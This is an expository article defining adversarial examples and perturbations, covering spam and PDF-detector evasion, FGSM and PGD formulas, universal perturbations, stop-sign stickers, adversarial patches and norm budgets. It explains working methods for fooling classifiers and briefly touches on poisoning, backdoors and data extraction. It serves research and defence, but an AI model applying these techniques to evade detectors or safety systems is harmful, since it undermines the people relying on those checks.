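# Adversarial examples and adversarial perturbations: a working definition and its elements

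## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately designed to make a trained machine-learning model give an incorrect output. In the standard example, an attacker adds a faint, carefully calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda. An image-recognition model then labels the photograph "gibbon" with high confidence, although a person still sees a panda. OpenAI's blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) includes this example and another in which an altered photograph of a washer is printed on ordinary paper and photographed again with a smartphone, and a model labels the result "safe". Researchers have also made adversarial examples from emails, sound recordings and PDF files.

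### Classifiers, and the assumption an attacker breaks

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are functions that take an input and return one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for instance, takes an email and returns "spam" or "legitimate". The classifier receives the input as a row of numbers. A 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale image of a handwritten digit becomes 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. For an email, the numbers may record which words from a vocabulary occur in it.

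A training algorithm uses correctly labeled examples to adjust the function's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. After training, the parameters stay fixed and the model is used on inputs that were not in the training data. Researchers call this stage "test time", and they usually judge a model by the share of correct labels it gives on a test set held back from training.

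A good test score predicts later performance only if later inputs resemble those in the test set. The usual assumption is that all training and test examples come independently from the same distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). In the keynote write-up *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) points out that an attacker violates both parts of this assumption. The inputs are no longer identically distributed, because the attacker looks for unusual ones, such as a doctored stop sign. They are also no longer independent, because an attacker who finds one input the model gets wrong can submit it repeatedly. A model that is right on 99% of its test set may therefore be wrong on every input an attacker submits.

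The same lecture suggests that the subject drew little attention for so long because, until about 2013, image classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures that a contrived mistake was unremarkable.

### Where the term came from

Spammers were using adversarial examples before most researchers studied them. By the early 2000s they were getting past statistical filters by inserting innocent words into their messages and breaking up incriminating ones with stray punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a formal game between a filter and a spammer. The filter, called naive Bayes, gives each word a score for how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, adds the scores, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A spammer who knows the scores adds the words that lower the total most. In an invented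 example, a message is 2.5 points over the threshold and each of the best innocent words takes off 1.5, so adding two gets it through.

In the experiment, the spammer earned 20 units for every spam message delivered and paid one unit for every word added, so it was worth adding up to 20 words. The test messages came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of these when the spammer made no changes, all 481 when the spammer could add words, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms. A filter built to expect the added words missed 93. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs and methods, which they concede is unlikely in practice. In their model, the spammer can change an advertisement only so far because it still has to sell the product.

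For some years it was an open question whether classifiers more complicated than naive Bayes would be harder to fool. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, including neural networks. The detectors counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding content is easy, so the researchers let their simulated attacker only add keywords. The attacker followed the gradient of the detector's score, which shows how fast the score falls as each keyword's count rises. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to fool a linear detector. The neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool, because their scores were so flat in places that the gradient gave the attacker no direction. Much of this apparent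 robustness disappeared when the researchers also made the altered files statistically more similar to legitimate ones.

The attack also worked nearly as well when the attacker used a stand-in for the detector, trained on 100 files labeled by querying the real one. To illustrate the attack, Biggio and colleagues altered an image of a handwritten "3" until a classifier labeled it a "7", though in the simplest version of the attack the image only weakly resembled a 7.

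The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They wanted to understand how image-recognition networks work, and they asked how small a change to a correctly classified picture would make a network give a particular wrong label. For every picture and network they tried, a change too small to notice was enough. They got AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, to label a range of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Random noise was far less effective. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when noise had made the images hardly readable, while much weaker, calculated changes brought its accuracy to zero.

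They also reported that the altered images fooled networks other than the one they were made for, even networks trained on different data. That finding is real, but the rates varied widely. In one test, altered digits always fooled the network they were made for, but they fooled a second network, trained on a separate half of the data, 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. The rate rose to 43% only when the researchers enlarged the changes by about 40% on average, while the rate for noise stayed below 3%.

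The practice is older than the name. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) complain that many papers date its start to 2014, when the work on deep networks became widely known, and then rediscover what security researchers already knew. They describe the doctored spam of 2004 as the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers, though nobody used that term at the time. Ian Goodfellow says he coined it while helping to write the ostrich paper. Much of the later disagreement over the definition goes back to the meeting of two lines of work, one on attackers and the other on the inner workings of networks.

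### Poisoning, theft and extraction

Adversarial examples are only one way that someone with access to a machine-learning system can attack it. The other attacks are easiest to place by following the system from its training data, to the parameters that training produces, to the finished model that turns new inputs into outputs.

Poisoning is an attack on the training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that someone who controlled 1% of the messages used to train SpamBayes, a spam filter, could make the filter useless or stop a chosen person from receiving particular emails. The emails the victim then misses are ordinary, and the filter blocks them because of what it learned in training.

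In model theft, the attacker sends inputs to a finished model, records the outputs, and trains a copy on them. In private data extraction, the attacker recovers information about the training set; Goodfellow mentions social security numbers recovered from a language model. Neither attack requires the model to make a mistake, and accurate outputs are useful for model theft.

These attacks overlap. In the PDF experiment, the stand-in detector was a rough copy of the model under attack and was used to build adversarial examples. Backdoors are harder to classify. An attacker tampers with the training data or the model so that a particular mark, such as a sticker on a stop sign, will later cause a particular error. The marked sign is an input meant to cause a mistake, but it works because of the earlier tampering, so Biggio and Roli classify backdoors as poisoning. Their terminology is not entirely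 consistent, however. A table in their paper equates adversarial examples with evasion attacks, which act through the inputs to a trained model, while in the abstract the term also covers manipulated training data. The narrower usage is more common and more useful, since protecting a training set is a different job from protecting a finished model.

### A narrow definition and a broad one

Even among people who agree that adversarial examples belong to test time, two definitions are in circulation.

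Under the narrow definition, an adversarial example is made by slightly altering an input that the model handles correctly. Szegedy and colleagues used the term this way, and this usage has lasted. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a mathematical paper, still opens with a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

The broad definition comes from the 2017 OpenAI post by Goodfellow and five colleagues, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designs on purpose "to cause the model to make a mistake". This definition does not require an original input or a small change to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted it in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because they thought the important feature of an adversarial example was that an adversary supplied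 it, rather than any special property of the input.

The panda satisfies both definitions, but some examples satisfy only the broad one. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag after deliberately looking for a setting that would fool a good commercial model. The model gave the picture a single tag, "material", while his family could at least tell that it was fruit and guessed apple first. He counts the picture as an adversarial example because heTook it to fool the model, but it does not meet the narrow definition because he did not make it by altering an existing photograph. Gilmer and colleagues describe a more practical case, in which people illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and evade automatic copyright detection by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. These streams also meet only the broad definition, because the alteration is obvious, even though viewers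 do not mind it.

The narrow definition has survived despite leaving out cases like these, partly because it makes experiments cheaper. If the change is small enough, the altered picture presumably shows the same thing as the original, so the researcher can reuse the original's label without paying someone to look at every image. Also, not everyone who studies adversarial examples cares about attackers. The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in his notebook page *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018) that these inputs interest him for what they reveal about what networks are doing, rather than as security holes. Tiny changes with large effects are useful for that purpose, while a badly cropped image of a boxing match is not.

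Individual researchers have not kept to one definition either. Goodfellow and Samy Bengio helped write two papers, both presented in 2017, that define the term differently. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* defines an adversarial example as a piece of input data "modified very slightly" with the intention of causing an error. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* defines adversarial examples as "malicious inputs designed to fool machine learning models", of any kind. A year later, Goodfellow remarked that the whole community had not accepted any standard definition and that usage had changed over time. He felt that having coined the term gave him some right to push the broad definition. Standards bodies, including the US agency NIST, have since written their own glossary entries.

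### A working definition

The rest of this discussion uses a definition close to the broad one. An adversarial example is an input deliberately designed so that a trained model, in use, gives an output that is incorrect by a stated standard. "In use" excludes poisoned training data. "By a stated standard" is included because an output can only be incorrect relative to some standard, whether a true label, a human judgement, a specification or a policy, and people who write about adversarial examples often don't say which they mean.

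Many adversarial examples also have a starting point and a measurable change, so the full list of elements has five entries.

The **clean input** is the unaltered input from which someone made the adversarial example. The narrow definition requires one, but an attacker who composes an input from scratch, or photographs an apple in a bag, doesn't start from one.

The adversarial perturbation is the difference between an adversarial example and its clean input. For images, researchers subtract the clean image from the adversarial one, pixel by pixel. For emails or PDF files, they must first decide what to count, and different choices give different perturbations.

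**The limit on the change.** Experimenters usually set a maximum size for the change, called the perturbation budget. They disagree about what this limit should represent. Some want a change that nobody can see, while others want one that leaves the content intact. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that a serious attacker would keep the change as small as possible.

**The incorrect output.** A test can compare the model's answer for the altered input with its answer for the clean input, the correct label for the clean input, or the correct label for the altered input. These comparisons can give different results. Another question is whether an attempt that fails to cause an error still counts as an adversarial example, and Goodfellow maintains that it does.

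The broad definition requires **deliberate design**. If a passer-by had taken the apple photograph by accident, it would not be an adversarial example, even with the same pixels and the same wrong tag. Some researchers find this sensible because security is about people with intentions, but the photographer's intent is irrelevant to anyone studying why the model failed.

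## The clean input, the altered input and the difference between them

If x is the clean input and x′ is the altered one, the adversarial perturbation is

δ = x′ − x

For a handwritten digit, δ is a row of 784 numbers, like the image itself. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, an entry of +0.1 means the attacker brightened that pixel by a tenth of the full range, and an entry of 0 means the pixel is unchanged. Papers also write the perturbation as η, r or v. Some use the word "perturbation" only for the smallest δ that makes the model's answer wrong, as in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019).

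Attackers normally work in the other direction. They calculate δ and then add it to the clean input.

### One signed step

During training, the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on each example. Here θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a probability close to 1, and it rises as that probability falls. A training algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

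An attacker can apply the same procedure, backpropagation, to the pixels while keeping the parameters fixed. For each pixel, it computes how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. These numbers form the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. Changing the pixel values slightly in the direction of this gradient makes the model worse at this particular picture.

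The fast gradient sign method turns the gradient into a perturbation in one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ε is the perturbation budget, in this case the most that any one pixel may change, and "sign" replaces each positive number with +1 and each negative number with −1. If the gradient at three pixels is 0.3, −0.002 and 1.1, and ε is 0.01, the attacker changes those pixels by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01. The attacker can ignore how large the gradient is at each pixel because the limit applies to every pixel separately, so changing one pixel by less doesn't allow a larger change at another. As long as the loss changes linearly with the pixel values, changing every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign raises the loss the most.

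The result also has to be a valid image, so the attacker resets any pixel below black or above white. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attack methods, includes this clipping step. Xu and colleagues give a version with a minus sign for targeted attacks. The attacker picks a wrong label t, calculates the gradient of the loss for t, and steps against it, which makes t more probable. For both targeted and untargeted attacks, the attacker needs the model's parameters, or a stand-in model whose gradients are similar enough.

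The panda picture was made with this method. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 and tested GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Google researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In their figure, the network labels the clean photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the figure.

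An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 steps, and Goodfellow and colleagues describe their ε as about the size of one such step after GoogLeNet has converted the image to its own scale. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), the change is too small for a standard 8-bit PNG file to store. If that is right, the researchers could give the altered panda to the network as numbers but could not have saved it as an ordinary image file.

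The method also worked on whole test sets. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a large change that still leaves the digits readable, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A maxout neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

### Many short steps

A gradient describes the loss only close to the input at which the attacker calculated it. Since a network's loss is generally curved, one long step can overshoot or head off in a direction that soon stops being useful. The usual remedy is to take many short steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied this method, projected gradient descent, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Each step has the form

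xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

In this formula xᵗ is the altered input after t steps, α is the length of a step, and Π is the projection, which moves the input back to the nearest point that the budget allows. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and each step is 0.01. Three upward steps bring the pixel to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, so the projection puts it back at 0.53. If the gradient then changes sign, the pixel is free to come down again. (The word "descent" is confusing, because the attacker is climbing. The procedure descends on the negative of the loss.)

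The attacker can also start the search from a random point within the budget instead of from the clean input, and repeat it from many such points. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several images. The searches ended with very similar losses but at different points, which were about as far apart as two random points within the budget and lay in nearly perpendicular directions. One clean image can therefore have a great many very different adversarial perturbations that are about equally harmful.

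Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this clustering that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they conceded that their search might have missed isolated, more harmful perturbations. Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that a digit image can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours within the budget, and that when an attack runs out of time without finding an adversarial example, we still don't know whether one exists.

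Both gradient methods above fix the size of the change and look for the most damage. The method that Szegedy and colleagues used for their ostrich pictures fixes the damage and looks for the smallest change. In Xu and colleagues' notation, it minimises

c‖x − x′‖² + L(θ, x′, t)

The first term is the squared distance from the clean image, and the second is small when the model gives the target label t. The attacker tries different values of the constant c until the altered image is as close as possible to the clean one while the model still labels it t. The two kinds of search will generally return different perturbations δ for the same image and model, so "the" adversarial perturbation of an image means little without a stated method and budget.

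### Same size, different effect

A linear classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose a model computes a score for an image by multiplying each of its 784 pixel values by a weight, then adding the results and a constant. It classifies the image as a "3" if the score is positive and as "not 3" if it is negative. Each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the clean image scores +2. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.1.

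For a linear score the gradient is just the list of weights, so the attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change takes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 off the score. That is almost nothing, but there are 784 of them and they all push the same way:

0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92

The score falls from +2 to −1.92, and the model now answers "not 3".

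If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, each pixel still moves the score by 0.005, but about half of the changes raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The total shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. Changing the answer would require a shift of more than 14 standard deviations, which in practice never happens.

The two perturbations are the same size by any of the usual measures. Each changes all 784 pixels, with a largest change of 0.1, and moves the image a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the original. They differ only in their pattern of plus and minus signs. Knowing that an image was changed "by at most 0.1 per pixel" is therefore not enough to tell whether the change has any effect.

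The example assumes that every pixel can get either lighter or darker. In a scanned digit, most pixels are almost pure black or pure white, and a black pixel can't get darker. If clipping cancelled half of the changes, the score would shift by only 1.96, to +0.04, and the digit would still be classified correctly. The attacker would then need a slightly larger ε.

If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the calculated pattern shifts the score by εmn. With weights of equal size, random signs shift it by only about εm√n. The calculated pattern therefore shifts the score about √n times as much, which is 28 times for a small image of a digit and nearly 390 times for a colour photograph at the size GoogLeNet takes, with about 150,000 numbers. When a model has only a few inputs, each one has to change by a large amount to shift the output substantially. In *Adversarial Examples*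 (2018), a survey, a toy network's output goes from 0.27 to 0.82 after a change of 0.5 to each of three inputs.

Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the example carries over because designers build networks largely from near-linear pieces, which make them easier to train. A perturbation calculated as if the network were linear should therefore still increase its errors. The success of their one-step method is evidence for this. For a purely linear model, the method gives the exact worst change. One such model, which told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, got 99% of the altered digits wrong at ε = 0.25. A person would not recognise the pattern of that worst change as having anything to do with 3s or 7s.

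Training maxout networks on digits with random noise did little to prepare them for adversarial digits, because the noise had the right size but almost never the right pattern of signs. The networks still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits when the training noise moved every pixel by exactly ε up or down, and 90.4% when it took any value between −ε and ε. A network trained on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method misclassified 17.9%.

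Researchers still disagree about how far the number of pixels explains the problem. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution pictures in stages, which changed the number of pixels but kept the subject the same. They report that attacks were easier at higher resolutions across a range of network designs. Forcing a particular wrong label needed only a modestly larger change than causing any error, and that gap also shrank as resolution rose.

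This fits the linear account, but it also fits a rival account that attributes adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, regardless of the model. The geometric proofs assume that the images of each class are spread fairly smoothly through image space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that images become more concentrated in small regions as resolution rises, so the assumption fails at high resolutions, where the proofs depend on it. They leave open whether adversarial examples result from the geometry together with the data or from the way people build networks.

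The effect of a perturbation also depends on the model that receives the input. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool an ordinary maxout network, which misclassified 89.4% of them. A network that had trained on adversarial examples misclassified 19.6% of the digits altered using the ordinary network. The method of alteration was the same in both tests, so no one could have predicted the difference from the size of the perturbations.

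### What the two inputs share

In the usual experiment, the clean and altered inputs have the same true label and look the same to a person, but the model's outputs for them differ.

The shared label is normally an assumption, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call the proximity assumption: if x′ is close enough to x, then c(x′) = c(x) almost always, where c gives the correct label. This is hard to doubt for a change as small as the one made to the panda image. A larger change can alter the correct label, and then the model's new answer may be right.

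An altered input doesn't always have to look the same as the original, and outside images, looking the same may not mean much. An altered malicious PDF only has to remain harmful, and altered spam has to keep its sales pitch. In each case, the altered input keeps whatever the attacker needs from the original, which for a picture is usually what it shows.

### Which of the two is clean?

Distance is symmetric, so we cannot tell from the distance alone which input is the original. If x′ is within 0.1 of x, then x is within 0.1 of x′, and subtracting δ from x′ gives x.

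Mu and Lim formally defined x′ as an adversarial example of x if x′ lies within a distance ε of x, the model labels x correctly, and the model labels x′ incorrectly. They also considered the reverse case, in which the model gets the original wrong and a close neighbour right, and asked whether the original should then count as an adversarial example of the neighbour. They left that question open and kept the definition because it is widely accepted and matches most people's intuition.

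Suppose someone uploads a holiday photograph of a husky, and a model labels it "wolf". A researcher slightly brightens a few of its pixels, and the model now labels it "husky". If the brightened picture is x and the holiday photograph is x′, the pair meets every condition in the formal definition. Yet the holiday photograph came first, and nobody designed it to fool anything.

An input is "clean" if it existed before the attack and nobody had altered it for the attack. A clean image can still be blurry or have the wrong label in the dataset, and the model can still get it wrong. Because "clean" describes an input's history, a researcher who lost the file names and dates might not be able to tell the clean image from the altered one by their pixel values alone.

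Some defences try to determine from the input alone whether it has been altered. Xu and colleagues describe detectors that check whether an input is benign or adversarial before it reaches the main model. Such a detector has to rely on traces that the alteration may have left, and it can flag a clean input or miss an altered one.

### One perturbation, many clean inputs

So far each δ has belonged to one clean input. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether a single perturbation, v, could fool a network on most images. They required that v be small and that adding it change the network's label for at least a chosen share of all natural images.

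The algorithm starts with a perturbation v = 0 and goes through a set of training pictures one at a time. If the current v already changes the label of a picture, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that would give the picture, with v already added, a different label, and adds that change to v. If v has grown past the size limit, a projection shrinks it back. The algorithm goes through the pictures again until v changes the labels of enough of them.

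The researchers used 10,000 pictures to calculate v, let no pixel change by more than 10 brightness levels out of 255, and tested the result on 50,000 other pictures. On each network, adding the same barely visible pattern to all of these pictures changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of them. Even a v calculated from 500 pictures, too few to include one from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, changed more than 30% of the labels on GoogLeNet. A pattern made for one network, VGG-19, also changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels on the five other networks. Presenting the training pictures in a different order produced a different v that also worked.

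Each altered picture here still has its own clean counterpart, and the difference is the same for every pair, except where pixel values are clipped to the valid range. Yet on VGG-19 about 22% of the pictures kept their labels, so knowing δ completely, including its signs, is not enough to predict its effect on a given picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted changed labels rather than errors, so if a network got a clean picture wrong and v corrected it, that counted as a success.

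### Stickers on a stop sign

The clean counterpart is harder to find when an attack takes place in the physical world. The printed washer picture is an intermediate case. The digital image had an exact δ before printing, but the smartphone's photograph of the printout has its own lighting and angle, so no clean file matches it pixel for pixel.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered a real stop sign. A perturbation for a road sign, unlike a digital one, must work from many distances and angles and use colours a printer can reproduce. A camera must also be able to pick it up, so it can't be as faint as the panda's, and it must fit on the sign, because the attacker doesn't control the background.

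They built these demands into the search for δ, which minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + N + the average of L(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), t)

M is a mask, a grid of ones where stickers may go and zeros everywhere else. The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets the weight of that term. N penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The average runs over many pictures xᵢ of stop signs, some photographed under different conditions and some cropped or brightened artificially. Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to fit the sign in each picture. The target label t was a speed limit sign.

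To decide where the stickers should go, the researchers first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The changes were concentrated on the parts of the sign where the network was most vulnerable. The researchers placed the mask there, shaped it to look like graffiti or abstract art, and ran the search again. Then they printed the result, cut it out and stuck it on the sign.

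The researchers tested two classifiers they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN recognised 17 common US signs and was right on 91% of its test set. They trained GTSRB-CNN on German signs, but with US stop signs in place of the German ones, and it was right on 95.7% of its test set. In the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet away. In the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a smartphone mounted on a car as they drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier returned the target label.

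| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white "abstract art" stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white "abstract art" stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

A stationary rate of 100% means that all 15 photographs were classified as the target label, some by a narrow margin. At five feet and an angle of 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. The researchers cropped each photograph to the sign by hand before classifying it. With random cropping that kept at least most of the sign in view, the target-label rate fell to an average of 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, though other wrong labels brought the total error rates to 90% and 100%.

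A car needs an object detector to find signs in a whole scene, because its camera images aren't already cropped to the sign. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), another group tried the stickers on the leading detectors of the time and did not fool them. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method could attack detectors. The original experiment is good evidence that printed changes can remain effective at different distances and angles and in ordinary daylight, but much weaker evidence about how a complete driving system would behave.

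In Eykholt and colleagues' experiment, x is a photograph of an unaltered stop sign, taken from the same distance and angle as the photograph of the altered one. They counted an attack as a success only if the classifier labeled the clean photograph correctly. This is a sensible control, because if the classifier misclassifies a plain sign from 40 feet, its error on the altered sign can't be attributed to the stickers. But subtracting one photograph from the other doesn't give the δ that the algorithm calculated. The difference also includes camera noise and any change in the light, and if the photographs are misaligned by a pixel, the edges of all four letters show up as large differences. The photographs are matched even less closely in the drive-by test, where the clean frames come from a separate drive past the sign.

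Here it makes more sense to call the unaltered sign the clean counterpart and the stickers the perturbation. Each photograph is then an input produced from the altered sign. The attack in *Adversarial camera stickers* doesn't fit even this account, because the attacker puts a sticker with a pattern of dots on the camera and leaves the sign alone. In that case, the clean counterpart is the same view through a clean lens.

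### Patches

The stop-sign stickers are attached to the object being classified, whereas the sticker that Brown, Mané and colleagues designed in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) can sit beside it. The sticker works in almost any scene, so the attacker doesn't need to know the lighting, the camera angle or what else is in the picture, and could put the design online for other people to print. When they placed it on a table next to the object that the classifier was supposed to recognise, the classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

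A patch replaces pixels, whereas the perturbations above add to them. If p is the patch, then in a digital version of the attack x′ equals p inside the patch and x everywhere else. The difference is then δ = p − x inside the patch and zero outside it. This δ depends on what the patch covers, so the same sticker gives a different δ on a white table than on a dark one, and both contain changes far too large to miss. Unlike a universal perturbation, which has the same δ in every picture, a patch keeps only p the same. Limiting how much each pixel may change is of little use for patches, and it makes more sense to limit the patch's area.

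The most obvious clean counterpart is a photograph of the same table without the sticker. The difference between the two outputs combines the effect of the special pattern with the effect of adding any sticker, which hides part of the scene and adds a new object. Comparing the altered photograph with one that has an ordinary sticker of the same size in the same place would show how much of the change comes from the pattern.

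The patch may not disturb the model's recognition of the other objects. A classifier of this kind gives one label to the whole picture. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) argues that the attack works to some extent by adding a very strong "toaster" that outweighs everything else in the scene, even if no person would see a toaster there. On that view, the patch is more like a real toaster on the table than like the faint pattern on the panda. The same paper studies patches against object detectors, which label each object separately, and keeps the patch from overlapping the objects of interest. The clean counterpart is easier to name in that setup, because the pixels showing those objects can be the same with and without the patch.

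## How much the input may change

An experiment on adversarial examples needs a limit on how far the attacker may move from the clean input. Without one, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and count the model's correct answer, "dog", as a successful attack. Researchers usually measure the size of the perturbation δ with a norm, which gives a single number, and require it to be no larger than the budget ε.

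### Four norms

A four-pixel example image has brightness values 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90. An attacker raises the second value by 0.03 and lowers the third by 0.04, so δ = (0, 0.03, −0.04, 0). The size of this change is different under each of the four commonly used norms.

| Norm | What it measures | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many values changed | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| L1 | Total change, ignoring signs | 0.03 + 0.04 | 0.07 |
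| L2 | Straight-line distance | √(0.03² + 0.04²) | 0.05 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | the larger of 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.04 |

The survey *Adversarial Examples* gives the general formula:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 or 2 gives L1 or L2. As p grows, the largest change makes up more of the total, and in the limit only that change counts, which gives L∞. L0 isn't strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same, but most papers call it one.

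The norm ball of a clean input is the set of inputs within ε of it, and which inputs it contains depends on the norm. If an attacker turns one pixel of a 784-pixel digit from black to white, the change has size 1 under the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms. If the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1, the size is 784 under L0, 78.4 under L1, 2.8 under L2 and 0.1 under L∞. An L∞ limit of 0.3 therefore allows only the second change, and an L0 limit of 10 allows only the first. Researchers can also limit two norms at once. *IWA* (2021), a paper on attacks that use the model's internal parameters, combines L0 with either L1 or L2.

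For colour photographs, papers usually write L∞ budgets as fractions of 255, the highest red, green or blue value in an ordinary image file. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by up to 8.

### Two reasons for a limit

Many papers limit the change so that people won't notice it. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the security argument with a person wearing a disguise at an airport. If a guard recognises the disguise, the guard can detain the person even if the disguise fooled the face-recognition software. On this view, ε should be below the point at which people start to notice the change, and a good norm follows human vision.

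Goodfellow sets the limit so that the researcher can reuse the clean picture's label, which he calls propagating labels. Ideally, he would test a classifier on every possible input, so he wants the limit, ε, to be as large as possible, as long as everything inside the norm ball keeps that label. He describes the belief that perturbations should be imperceptible as a common misconception.

The two reasons can lead to very different budgets. Mądry and colleagues designed their classifier of handwritten digits to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, enough to turn a black background visibly grey. That is far too much if the change must go unnoticed, but it may be acceptable if the image only has to show the same digit.

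Goodfellow used the label argument to compare norms on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. He looked for the closest pairs of images that show different digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. He then compared the distances within these pairs with the distance between a 4 and the same 4 covered in random noise.

| Pair of images | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
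| A 3 and a 7 (closest under L0) | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| A 7 and a 9 (closest under L1) | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| A 4 and a 9 (closest under L2) | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| Another 4 and 9 (closest under L∞) | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The noisy 4 is still a 4, but its L2 distance from the original is 4.8, while a 4 and a 9 can be only 2.83 apart. An L2 budget large enough to include the noise would therefore also let an attacker turn one digit into another. Under L∞, the noisy 4 is 0.3 from the original, while the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart. Drawing or erasing a pen stroke changes a few pixels almost completely, which a low L∞ budget does not allow.

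L0 and L1 also do badly in this comparison, though Goodfellow says they can do better in others. He mostly wants to discourage the use of L2, and he recommends L∞ mainly for recognising objects in images.

The 0.76 in the table is too high to be a safe limit on L∞ changes. The image exactly halfway between that 4 and that 9 lies 0.38 from each. It can't be both a 4 and a 9, so at least one of the two digits loses its label after a change of 0.38 or less. The real limit may be lower still, because the dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the digits people could draw.

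### Changing the digit within the budget

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues searched for images like that halfway one. Their program took a test digit, found the closest training image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and altered the test digit towards that image within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labeled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

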